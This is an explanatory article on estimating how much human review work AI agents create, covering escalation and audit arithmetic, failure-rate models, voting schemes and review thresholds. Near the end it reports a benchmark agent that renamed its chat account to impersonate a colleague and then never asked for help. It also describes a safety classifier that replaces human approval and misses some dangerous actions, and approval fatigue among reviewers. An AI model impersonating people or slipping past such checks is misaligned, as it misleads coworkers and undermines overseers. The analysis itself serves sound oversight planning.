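# Estimating the human review burden of autonomous AI agents before release

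## What review burden is and what a forecast of it needs

The review burden of an AI agent is the time people still spend on work that an organisation has handed over to it. People take over the cases the agent passes to them, correct its mistakes and check samples of the work it finished alone. Companies use agents for customer-service chats, purchase orders and software changes, and what they save depends on how much of the work comes back to staff. An agent that gets nine cases in ten right can still save little if nobody can tell which cases are wrong, because staff then have to check all of them.

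Organisations want to know this load before release, while they can still narrow the agent's permissions, hire reviewers or drop the plan. Researchers estimate it with formulas built on the agent's reliability, with models of reviewers and queues, with benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with known answers) and with rehearsals on past cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the agent and the people around it can together reach the reliability that the work requires, and how much oversight and money that takes. This question suits all of these methods.

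### Agents, cases, steps and runs

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, adopts a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling other software. In practice, an agent is a language model plus a harness, the program that gives the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any test of an agent tests the two together, so a forecast for one pairing may not hold if either one changes.

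A case is one piece of work, such as a single refund request. A step is one decision or action within a case, such as looking up the order, checking the policy or issuing the payment. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at a case. Because a model's outputs vary, the agent can get the same case right on one run and wrong on the next. Running the agent five times on each of 200 refund requests gives 1,000 runs but only 200 cases. Chatrath and colleagues do not treat the repeats as new evidence about the wider population of work.

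Much confusion about review burden comes from mixing up steps and cases. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed a multinational company's purchasing log of 251,734 cases, averaging 6.3 recorded events each. They applied a rule that escalates rare, ambiguous or high-value situations. Under one setting of the rule, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of cases ran from start to finish without an escalation, because each step is another chance to trigger the rule. A vendor could quote either figure as the share of work the agent does alone. For staffing, the useful count is often human touches, the number of times a person must act in a case.

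Whether an agent handled a case correctly depends on the state of the world at the end of the run. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database may not contain a reservation. A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message can miss this kind of error, which then has to be fixed later.

### Escalation, correction and audit

An escalation passes an unfinished case or action to a person, either because the agent asks for help or because a rule stops it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its shopping platform. A monitoring algorithm flagged chats when the customer's problem exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer grew frustrated, and human supervisors could also step in on their own judgement.

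Customers also ask for a person, and the law may entitle them to one. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A more capable agent may prompt fewer such requests, but it cannot refuse them. Managers can also change the escalation rate. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short, an example that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) takes from the software company Salesforce. A falling escalation rate may therefore reflect either a better agent or a staff shortage.

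Correction is the work of repairing a result after someone finds an error in it. An audit is a human check on a sample of the work the agent completed alone. Audits take time even when the agent makes no mistakes, so the review burden never falls to zero in an organisation that keeps auditing.

Approval before an action belongs with escalation, because the agent waits for the answer, and checking afterwards belongs with audit. A minute of either costs the same in wages, but an approval needs a reviewer who is available immediately, while an audit can wait. Only approval can prevent irreversible harm. If the agent has already committed an irreversible action before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise calls for confirmation before high-impact actions by agents whose actions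 are irreversible.

Such actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible, though it could not see what happened downstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow. It recommends human decisions at set points, along with live monitoring and review in batches.

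Some human work falls outside all three parts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who use coding agents also write instructions in advance, draft plans with the agent and watch it work. An organisation that pays someone to watch an agent all day should budget for those hours separately, since they do not depend on how many cases go wrong.

### The burden as a sum

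The basic identity is short. Let E, A and C be the numbers of cases that staff take over, audit and correct in a month, and let e, a and c be the average minutes that each takes. Then

monthly hours = (E × e + A × a + C × c) / 60

In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 refund cases a month and escalates 8% of them. Staff audit 5% of the remaining 9,200 and have to correct 2% of them.

| Part | Cases per month | Minutes each | Hours per month |
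|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 800 | 12 | 160 |
| Audit | 460 | 6 | 46 |
| Correction | 184 | 30 | 92 |
| Total | | | 298 |

That is about two full-time jobs, or 1.8 minutes for every refund. Misjudging the correction rate by one percentage point changes the total more than twice as much as misjudging the escalation rate by one point. If the correction rate turns out to be 3% instead of 2%, the total rises by 46 hours. If the escalation rate turns out to be 9% instead of 8%, the total rises by 18.5 hours, because escalations take 20 more hours while audits and repairs take slightly less time.

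The correction line counts only the errors that somebody finds. Suppose the agent gets 184 refunds wrong. A random audit of one case in twenty will find about nine of them, even if the auditors make no mistakes. The staff will learn of the other 175 only if customers complain or the accounts fail to balance. If neither happened, the correction line would shrink to under five hours and the whole burden to about 211 hours. The agent would appear to need less supervision, but 175 customers would have the wrong refund. A low review burden is therefore a good sign only when it comes with an independent estimate of the errors that remain.

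The example also depends on two unsafe assumptions, that each escalated case needs only one touch and that it ends well. In a simulation on part of the purchasing log, Pal and Bhattacharya counted an average of 3.02 touches per case under a strict escalation rule. The review success rate is the probability that a case sent to a person ends up right. If it were 90% for the refunds, 80 of the 800 escalated cases would come back, adding 40 hours of work at 30 minutes each. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of the chats they studied led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. People rather than the agent had handled the great majority of those chats.

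### Needless escalations and missed errors

An escalation rule can fail in two ways. A needless escalation sends a person a case that the agent would have handled correctly, which wastes staff time immediately. If the refund agent would have settled 600 of its 800 escalated cases correctly, staff spent 120 of the 160 hours on needless escalations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which tests agents on simulated retail customers, includes cases that the agent should have refused by itself. A missed error is a wrong result that goes through without review. It takes no staff time at first, but later requires correction or causes harm that nobody traces back to it.

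Reducing missed errors usually increases unnecessary reviews, and vice versa, because the routing signal is imperfect. A routing signal is any observable score, such as the agent's stated confidence, used to decide which cases a person sees. Some wrong refunds have high confidence, and many correct ones have low confidence. Raising the confidence required for the agent to act alone therefore sends reviewers more correct refunds as well as more wrong ones, while lowering it lets more of both through without review.

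Pal and Bhattacharya show the effect on real purchasing records, using a simple simulated agent that always takes the historically most common next action. Loosening their rule cut human touches from 3.02 to 1.90 per case. It also cut the share of cases completed safely, with people stepping in where the rule required, from 55.6% to 45.2%. (They counted an action as correct only if it matched what happened next in the log, which is harsh on a sensible alternative.)

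Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar tradeoff in an automatic classifier that stands in for the human approver in the company's coding agent. A fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are imprecise because they are based on only 52 real incidents. A blocked action goes back to the agent first and reaches a person only after repeated blocks.

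*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives, for a simple case, the confidence below which an agent should escalate to a human reviewer. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, L the cost of the reviewer's labour, and W the cost of a wrong action. Escalating costs L. Acting alone costs nothing if the agent is right and W if it is wrong, for an average of (1 − p) × W. Escalating therefore costs less when p is below 1 − L/W. The rule assumes that the agent's estimate of p is accurate and that the reviewer gets the case right.

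With the refund figures, L is 12 minutes and W is 30 minutes, so the bar is 60%. An agent tuned only to save staff time would pay out refunds that had a 40% chance of being wrong. If the company thinks a wrong refund is as bad as four hours of lost work, the bar rises to 95%. Review burden is only one consideration, and a company that uses the forecast just to minimize it will choose a careless agent.

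Models do not come with the right threshold for escalating decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could therefore multiply the escalations from the same work. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted whether it would tend to escalate or make the decision itself.

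The trade-off is strict only for a given agent and a given signal. A clearer signal can reduce both failures at once. Chatrath and colleagues compared two systems on audits of clinical records. On their own, the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. Reaching the same overall reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The first system needed more review because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

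### What the forecaster does not know

Before release an organisation can fill in the identity only by estimate, and five of the inputs are hard to come by.

A forecast first needs the real mix of cases, since everything else in it depends on that mix. Records of past work are the best source, and rehearsals on held-out cases use them directly. But the agent will see only the cases routed to it. At Alibaba, these were standardised and made up less than 10% of all chats, so the full record would have misrepresented them. Past cases also cannot show everything an agent might do with them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release cannot list every failure, because developers build agents to choose their own sequences of actions.

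Benchmarks and formulas based on step reliability (the probability that the agent gets a single step right) give a first estimate of the error rate on that mix. Both can mislead when the test tasks are cleaner than the real work. Anthropic makes this point about capability tests, which usually run in an idealised setting without human interaction or real consequences. A trial run on the organisation's own cases gives a closer estimate, if somebody knows the right answers.

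A forecast should also account for whether reviewers can spot the agent's errors. Tests of routing signals on cases with known answers show how well the agent's confidence, or some other score, separates good results from bad, but not what a person would notice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone misses errors, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts that assume audits catch every mistake.

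Benchmarks provide no data on review time, so this input has to come from timing staff or from field data on similar deployments. Taobao's chats, for example, lasted 462 seconds on average, but most concerned non-standard problems that people handled from the start. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long a person would spend on a standard chat taken over from an agent partway through. Chatrath and colleagues treat the effort per review as constant to keep their formulas simple, but warn that it may vary a great deal between cases.

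Reviewer accuracy is probably the weakest of the five. Many forecasts assume a value for it. Experiments on human reviewers measure it, and an organisation can measure its own reviewers' accuracy by planting known errors among the requests for approval and counting how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The planted errors need to arrive at the pace of real work, because too many requests cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they are asked to approve more actions. Approval rates can't replace this test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts by one count and 97% by another. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figures don't show whether users reviewed them carefully or just clicked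 through. Nearly all the evidence on human oversight that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on predates agents that work through long tasks, and researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing suggestions hold for people reviewing actions.

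## Deriving failure rates from step reliability and task length

An organisation that has not yet run an agent on its own cases can still make a first estimate of how often it will fail. It needs the agent's step reliability and the number of steps in a case. If the reliability is p for every step, and the agent must get all n steps right, then

success rate = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. For short tasks, the failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the error rate per step.

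Suppose the invented refund agent needs six steps for each refund. To keep wrong refunds to 2%, it must get nearly 99.7% of its steps right. At 99%, it would get 5.9% of refunds wrong, and the monthly correction work would nearly triple, from 92 hours to 269, if staff found every error.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of step reliability. If an agent makes five errors in 500 test steps, the best estimate is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97.7% to 99.7%. Across that range, between 2% and 13% of six-step refunds would go wrong, and the failure rate for a 100-step task could be anywhere from 28% to 90%.

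The formula also assumes that steps are independent, so an error on one does not change the odds of an error on the next. It treats every step as equally reliable, and it counts a case as failed after any single error, even if the agent later corrects it.

### A constant chance of failure

Steps are hard to count consistently, because two people will divide the same refund into different numbers of steps and an agent may follow different steps from either. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. The data came from METR, a research organisation that gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and compared their success with the time people needed. METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

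Ord's hypothesis is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, given that it has not failed yet. This chance is the hazard rate, and the minutes are those a person would need, however fast the agent works. A constant hazard makes success decay the way a radioactive substance does. For a task of length t and an agent with a 50% horizon of h,

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

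An agent completes a task as long as its horizon h half the time, and one twice as long a quarter of the time. Doubling the length of any task squares its success rate. The success rate for a task of length t, 2^(−t/h), is the product formula with very small steps. If the task is split into n equal pieces, each succeeds with probability 2^(−t/(nh)), and multiplying these n probabilities gives 2^(−t/h) again. The forecaster therefore gets the same result whether they treat an hour's work as one step or sixty.

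To find the longest task that an agent completes at a required success rate s, solve the equation for t:

t = h × log2(1/s)

This gives task lengths of 0.32h for 80% success, 0.15h for 90% and 0.0145h for 99%, or about a third, a seventh and a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

The best agent in METR's early data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's own estimate was 15 minutes. The formula also predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than 51 seconds, so a company that required 99% reliability before skipping human review could have left very few of this agent's tasks unreviewed.

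Ord offered the model as a starting point. It fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, but Ord had not formally tested the two curves. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the human data mix people of different ability.

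### A declining chance of failure

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts that wear out or settle in. It adds a second parameter, the shape k, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When the shape parameter k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops to about 40% of its earlier value each time the agent gets ten times further into the task.

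Hamilton's fitted shape parameters were below 1 for every model. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that they ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and were about 0.37 for people. Ord dropped the constant-hazard assumption within weeks because the results were so consistent. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord describes the shape parameters as clustered around 0.6 and concludes that hazard probably declines. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but their shape parameters were nearly the same as those of older models.

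The two models agree at the 50% horizon by construction, and they disagree everywhere else. The table uses 0.6 as an illustrative shape.

| Task length | Success, constant hazard | Success, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

The upper rows matter most for review forecasts, since few organisations would hand over work that the agent gets wrong half the time. Suppose a refund takes a clerk 12 minutes and the agent's 50% horizon is two hours, so each refund is a tenth of the horizon. If the agent handled all 10,000 monthly refunds alone, the constant-hazard model predicts 670 wrong ones and the declining-hazard model about 1,600. At 30 minutes per repair, corrections would take 335 hours a month under the first model and about 800 under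 the second. An organisation that assumes a constant hazard could therefore hire fewer than half the people it needs for repairs.

The assumed hazard curve also affects how much an upgrade reduces failures. Suppose a new AI model doubles the horizon to four hours. Under a constant hazard, the share of wrong refunds falls by half, from 6.7% to 3.4%. With a shape of 0.6, it falls by only a third, from 16% to 11%. Halving the hazard at every point doubles every horizon only if the hazard is constant, although the web version of Ord's first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that it does so for any curve. With a shape of 0.6, halving the hazard throughout would make the horizons 3.2 times as long, so a doubled horizon reflects less than a halving of the hazard.

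At very high reliability, the models' estimates differ too much for either to be of much use. The agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of 104 seconds under a constant hazard, but on tasks of only about six seconds with a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible a priori, but concedes that the data do not settle which curve is right.

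Testing the agent on short tasks is more sensible than extrapolating to them. In a trial of 200 refunds with known answers, we would expect about 13 failures under the constant-hazard model and about 32 under the declining-hazard model, so the trial would usually distinguish the two.

### Easy and hard cases in the same data

A fitted shape parameter below 1 can reflect a mix of easy and hard cases rather than an agent that becomes safer as it works through a task. For example, an agent that never errs on half its cases and gets 98% of steps right on the other half has an average step reliability of 99%. Over 100 steps, it succeeds 57% of the time, whereas an agent with 99% reliability on every case would succeed 37% of the time. All the failures come from the hard cases. As those runs fail, easy cases make up a larger share of the surviving runs, so the overall failure rate per step falls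 even though the hazard within each case stays constant.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Zhao then proved that, under a standard model of mixed difficulty, the shape fitted across many tasks is only a lower limit on the shape within a task. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises as the agent works. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and mixed difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than most of the values that had convinced Ord.

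Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds at half the tasks of a certain length. If each run is a coin toss, two runs at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed half the time. METR's data lean towards the second pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

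Using such repeats, Zhao found no evidence that hazard declines within a task. The estimates for many of the strongest models suggested that it rises, but that result is fragile. In the newer of METR's two data releases, hazard appeared to rise for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had actual human timings. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder at the start than short ones.

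The cause doesn't affect the number of failures on METR's own mix of tasks, since the success curve is the same either way, but it matters when a company applies the curve to other work. METR's tasks vary widely, while a queue of refunds may be fairly uniform. If mixed difficulty explains the low shape, a uniform queue should follow the constant-hazard curve more closely, and the forecast of 670 wrong refunds may be more accurate than 1,600. A company whose refunds include a small group of complicated disputes should estimate failures for that group separately. Retrying those cases will probably not help much, because an agent that has failed a task once tends to fail it again.

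### Recovery, linked steps and longer inputs

Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If they repair a share r of their step errors, the effective step reliability rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r. At 99% reliability per step, repairing half the errors raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. A forecast that ignores recovery can therefore greatly overestimate the failure rate.

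It is harder to say how often recovery works. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using Claude to annotate each run from start to finish. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error that led to the failure. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover and go on to succeed. Even in these failed runs, agents repaired some errors before a different one caused the failure.

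Recovery attempts also add steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If a forecaster takes the step count n from logs of the agent's runs, it includes steps caused by the errors that the formula is supposed to predict.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the product formula. It ran 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as refreshing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, and on the subtasks separately. For chains of two, the product of the separate success rates matched the observed success rate of about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the observed rate was 74.4%.

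Part of that gap comes from the marking. An agent could pass a chain without getting every subtask right, as long as it produced the right final answer and final state and passed the earlier checks that later work depended on. Many real cases also allow for such errors. For example, a clerk can open the wrong screen, close it and still issue a refund correctly. Wan and colleagues' other explanation is that success is correlated, so a model that succeeds on the early parts of a simulated business system tends to succeed on the later parts too. They do not say how much each explanation contributes. They also left out two groups of tasks containing chains that no model passed. Including those groups lowers success on the longest chains to 60.9%.

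So the formula can be badly wrong even when its inputs are right. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes runs as tending either to go well or to derail badly. A review team would then see fewer failures than the formula predicts, but each would take longer to repair. Organisations with step-by-step records can check whether errors were independent in their own past cases, as Pal and Bhattacharya did with the purchasing log.

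Long tasks may also make each step harder. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96. Much of the decline came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for the first model these added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

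These tests used arithmetic exercises rather than agents at work, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. They still show a risk in measuring step reliability on short test cases and multiplying it across the steps of a longer task. An agent that correctly reads a two-line refund request may misread the same two lines in a long complaint.

Human time has a further weakness as a measure of difficulty. METR's longer tasks were different from its shorter ones, and many were probably harder too. A clerk might spend four hours on one obscure accounting problem or on a hundred routine invoices, and METR's scale would give both jobs the same length. Each invoice needs its own forecast, followed by a count of how many go wrong. Treating the batch as a single four-hour task would record one failure even if ninety-nine invoices were right.

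### Splitting the task and voting on each step

Designers can also make an agent less likely to fail on long tasks by changing how it works. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone that got one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes and have practically no chance of a perfect run.

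MAKER gives every move to a fresh call of the model. The call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

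1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising the probability of getting a step right to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step.

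Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with a required lead of three votes, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake. This took roughly three times as many calls as a single pass. They also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

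Voting works this well only on short sequences of steps. Two long sequences rarely match exactly, so the system must draw many samples before enough of them agree. At 99% reliability per step, voting on blocks of a thousand steps would take about 23,000 times as much compute as voting on single steps, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

Zhao's calculations give some independent support for splitting long tasks. When Qwen3-8B was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. In real work, someone or something has to confirm that the intermediate value is correct.

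The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every move has one right answer, a short description captures everything the model needs to know, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. Office tasks such as copying fields between forms or checking totals could also meet these conditions. When a refund depends on an ambiguous policy, however, the votes may share the same misreading. If the model picks the wrong reading four times in five, voting until one answer leads by three cuts its chance of being right from 20% to under 2%. The votes would look unanimous, so a reviewer would have less reason to open the case. Someone must also write the strategy and divide up the work before the agent starts, and a monthly count of corrections leaves out that time.

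### From failures to escalations

All these formulas estimate how many cases end up wrong if nobody steps in. How many cases reach a person depends on what the agent or an escalation rule notices. Let F be the failure rate, d the share of failing cases that the rule catches, and g the share of sound cases that it sends to a person needlessly. Then

escalation rate = F × d + (1 − F) × g

Suppose a rule for the same 10,000 refunds escalates half the failures and 5% of the sound cases. If the agent would get 670 refunds wrong, staff receive about 800 cases. If it would get 1,600 wrong, they receive 1,220. Failures more than double, but escalations rise by only about half. If the rule catches just 3% of the 1,600 failures and still escalates 5% of the sound cases, staff receive 468 cases, fewer than the 800 or so from the better agent, and 1,552 wrong refunds go through.

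A catch rate that low is realistic if the company relies on the agent to ask for help. The agents in Wan and colleagues' tests had one tool for asking a question and another for reporting that they were stuck. In 219 failed runs on the 20-subtask chains, they used one of these tools seven times. Carrying on was reasonable because these tasks were solvable, but agents also stopped in only eight of 1,710 runs on the chains that no model ever passed.

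Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, though the agents acted on it in only seven runs. A person reviewing the record might catch more of these errors, but would have to read more than the agent's closing message, which adds minutes to every audit.

The failure rate also leaves out how long each repair takes. In 77% of Wan and colleagues' failed runs on the 20-subtask chains, the agent did all the work correctly but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. A clerk might fix that in a minute by looking up the result. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a messier failure from an earlier benchmark. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never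 asked for help. Whoever cleaned up would have had to find and restore the renamed account as well as do the original job.

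## Models of which work to review and how much a reviewer can handle

An organisation that knows roughly how often its agent fails still has to decide which cases people should see, when to interrupt a long run and how many reviewers to hire. Long before AI agents existed, engineers and statisticians developed formulas for similar decisions about character-reading machines, mainframe computers, service queues and teams of robots. Most need only small changes to work for agents.

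### Which cases to review

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation rule assumes that the reviewer always gets the case right. Suppose instead that the reviewer fixes an error with probability q. With p again the agent's chance of being right, W the cost of a wrong result and L the cost of the review, staff should review the case if

(1 − p) × q × W > L

In the earlier example, a refund review takes 12 minutes and a wrong refund causes four hours of lost work. If reviewers fix 90% of errors, a review saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 12 / (0.9 × 240), or 5.6%. If they fix only half, the threshold rises to 10%, so worse reviewers should see fewer cases. They should see none if q × W is less than L, because a review would then take more time than it saves on average, even when an error is certain.

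Chow's rule is a model of which work to review when the reviewer is perfect. As given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule is that a machine should decline to answer when no answer has a probability above 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites C. K. Chow's papers on character recognition (1957) and on the trade-off between errors and rejections (1970).

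The machine does not need an exact probability. If c is 0.2, an answer with a probability of 0.88 and one with 0.96 both go ahead. But the estimate has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports a finding by Fumera and colleagues that Chow's rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A company whose agent is overconfident only about disputed charges could set a stricter threshold for those refunds. The cost of review can also differ between cases, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A refund that takes 30 minutes to review is worth reviewing only if the chance of error is at least about 14%.

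If the person instead redoes the case from scratch, handing over is worthwhile only when p is below h − L/W, where h is the person's own chance of getting it right. If h is 90%, the agent should hand over cases when its confidence is below 85%, compared with 94.4% when the reviewer checks the agent's result. When the agent is right 88% of the time, a person who is right 90% of the time improves accuracy too little to justify 12 minutes of work.

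Reviewers can also spend more time on riskier cases. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that the remaining risk falls exponentially with review time, at a rate of κ per minute. If θ is the value of a minute of review, the first minute is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds θ/(κW). Above that threshold, the best review time grows with the logarithm of the risk. If κ is 0.2, a 12-minute review catches 91% of errors. With θ set to one minute of labour, the threshold for a refund is 2.1%, and the best review time is about 8 minutes for a refund with a 10% chance of error and about 11 minutes for one with a 20% chance. Allowing short reviews makes it worthwhile to check some cases that do not justify a full review.

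Many organisations have a reliability target but no agreed price for an error. They can use selective prediction, which lets the agent keep the cases with the best routing signals and measures how many of those it gets wrong. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the term "selective classification" in 2010. The share of cases that the agent keeps is its coverage. Chatrath and colleagues combine coverage with the review success rate:

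overall reliability = coverage × reliability of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × review success rate

The refund agent handles 92% of its cases without escalating them and gets 98% of those right. If 90% of the escalated refunds end up right, overall reliability is 97.4%. To reach 98%, staff would have to get 98% of the escalated refunds right. Even perfect reviewers could not raise the total to 99%, so the company would have to escalate more cases or improve the agent. The number of extra cases it would have to escalate depends on how well the routing signal ranks cases, which the company can measure only by testing on real cases.

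Learning to defer goes further by training the system to choose between answering and passing the case to an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Such a system can learn to keep a case it finds difficult if people would do no better. But if it learns only from reviewed cases, it gets no feedback on the ones it keeps. In the content moderation model in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), for example, only human review reveals a post's true cost. Similarly, if an agent is confidently wrong about some type of refund and staff never see those refunds, the system has no data to correct the error. Random audits can supply that data.

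### How often to check a long run

A six-step refund needs at most one check, while a software migration may take hundreds of steps. Frequent checks waste the reviewer's time, but if they are rare, the agent can build a lot of work on an early mistake.

Suppose a check takes r minutes, each step has a chance λ of going wrong, and redoing a step takes c minutes. If staff check every k steps, checking costs r/k minutes per step. An error falls on average about halfway through the interval, so it spoils about k/2 steps. The expected cost per step is therefore

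r/k + λck/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k = √(2r/(λc))

If a check takes 5 minutes, 1% of steps go wrong and redoing a step takes a minute, the best interval between checks is about 32 steps. Over a run of 320 steps, the expected time spent on checks and rework is about 100 minutes, half on each.

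The best interval is not very sensitive to errors in λ. If 2% of steps actually go wrong, checking every 32 steps creates only 6% more burden than checking at the best interval. But the total burden would be 50% higher than forecast, so a company could be badly short of staff even with a nearly ideal schedule.

*A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) derived the same square-root formula for computers that save their progress in case of a crash. One installation took 15 seconds to save and failed about once every 14.7 hours, so by the formula it should have saved every 21 minutes. Young assumed that failures came at random at a constant rate and that the operator noticed each one immediately.

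An agent's mistakes are often silent, meaning that only a check can reveal them. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied such errors in computing in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. The factor of 2 in the formula holds only if the reviewer can find the first wrong step and keep everything before it. If staff have to redo the whole segment, an error spoils k steps instead of k/2, the best interval falls to √(r/(λc)), or about 22 steps, and the cost per step rises by 41%. Finding the first wrong step also takes time, but Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search through saved copies of the work. With 32 steps, a reviewer could find it by looking at about five of them.

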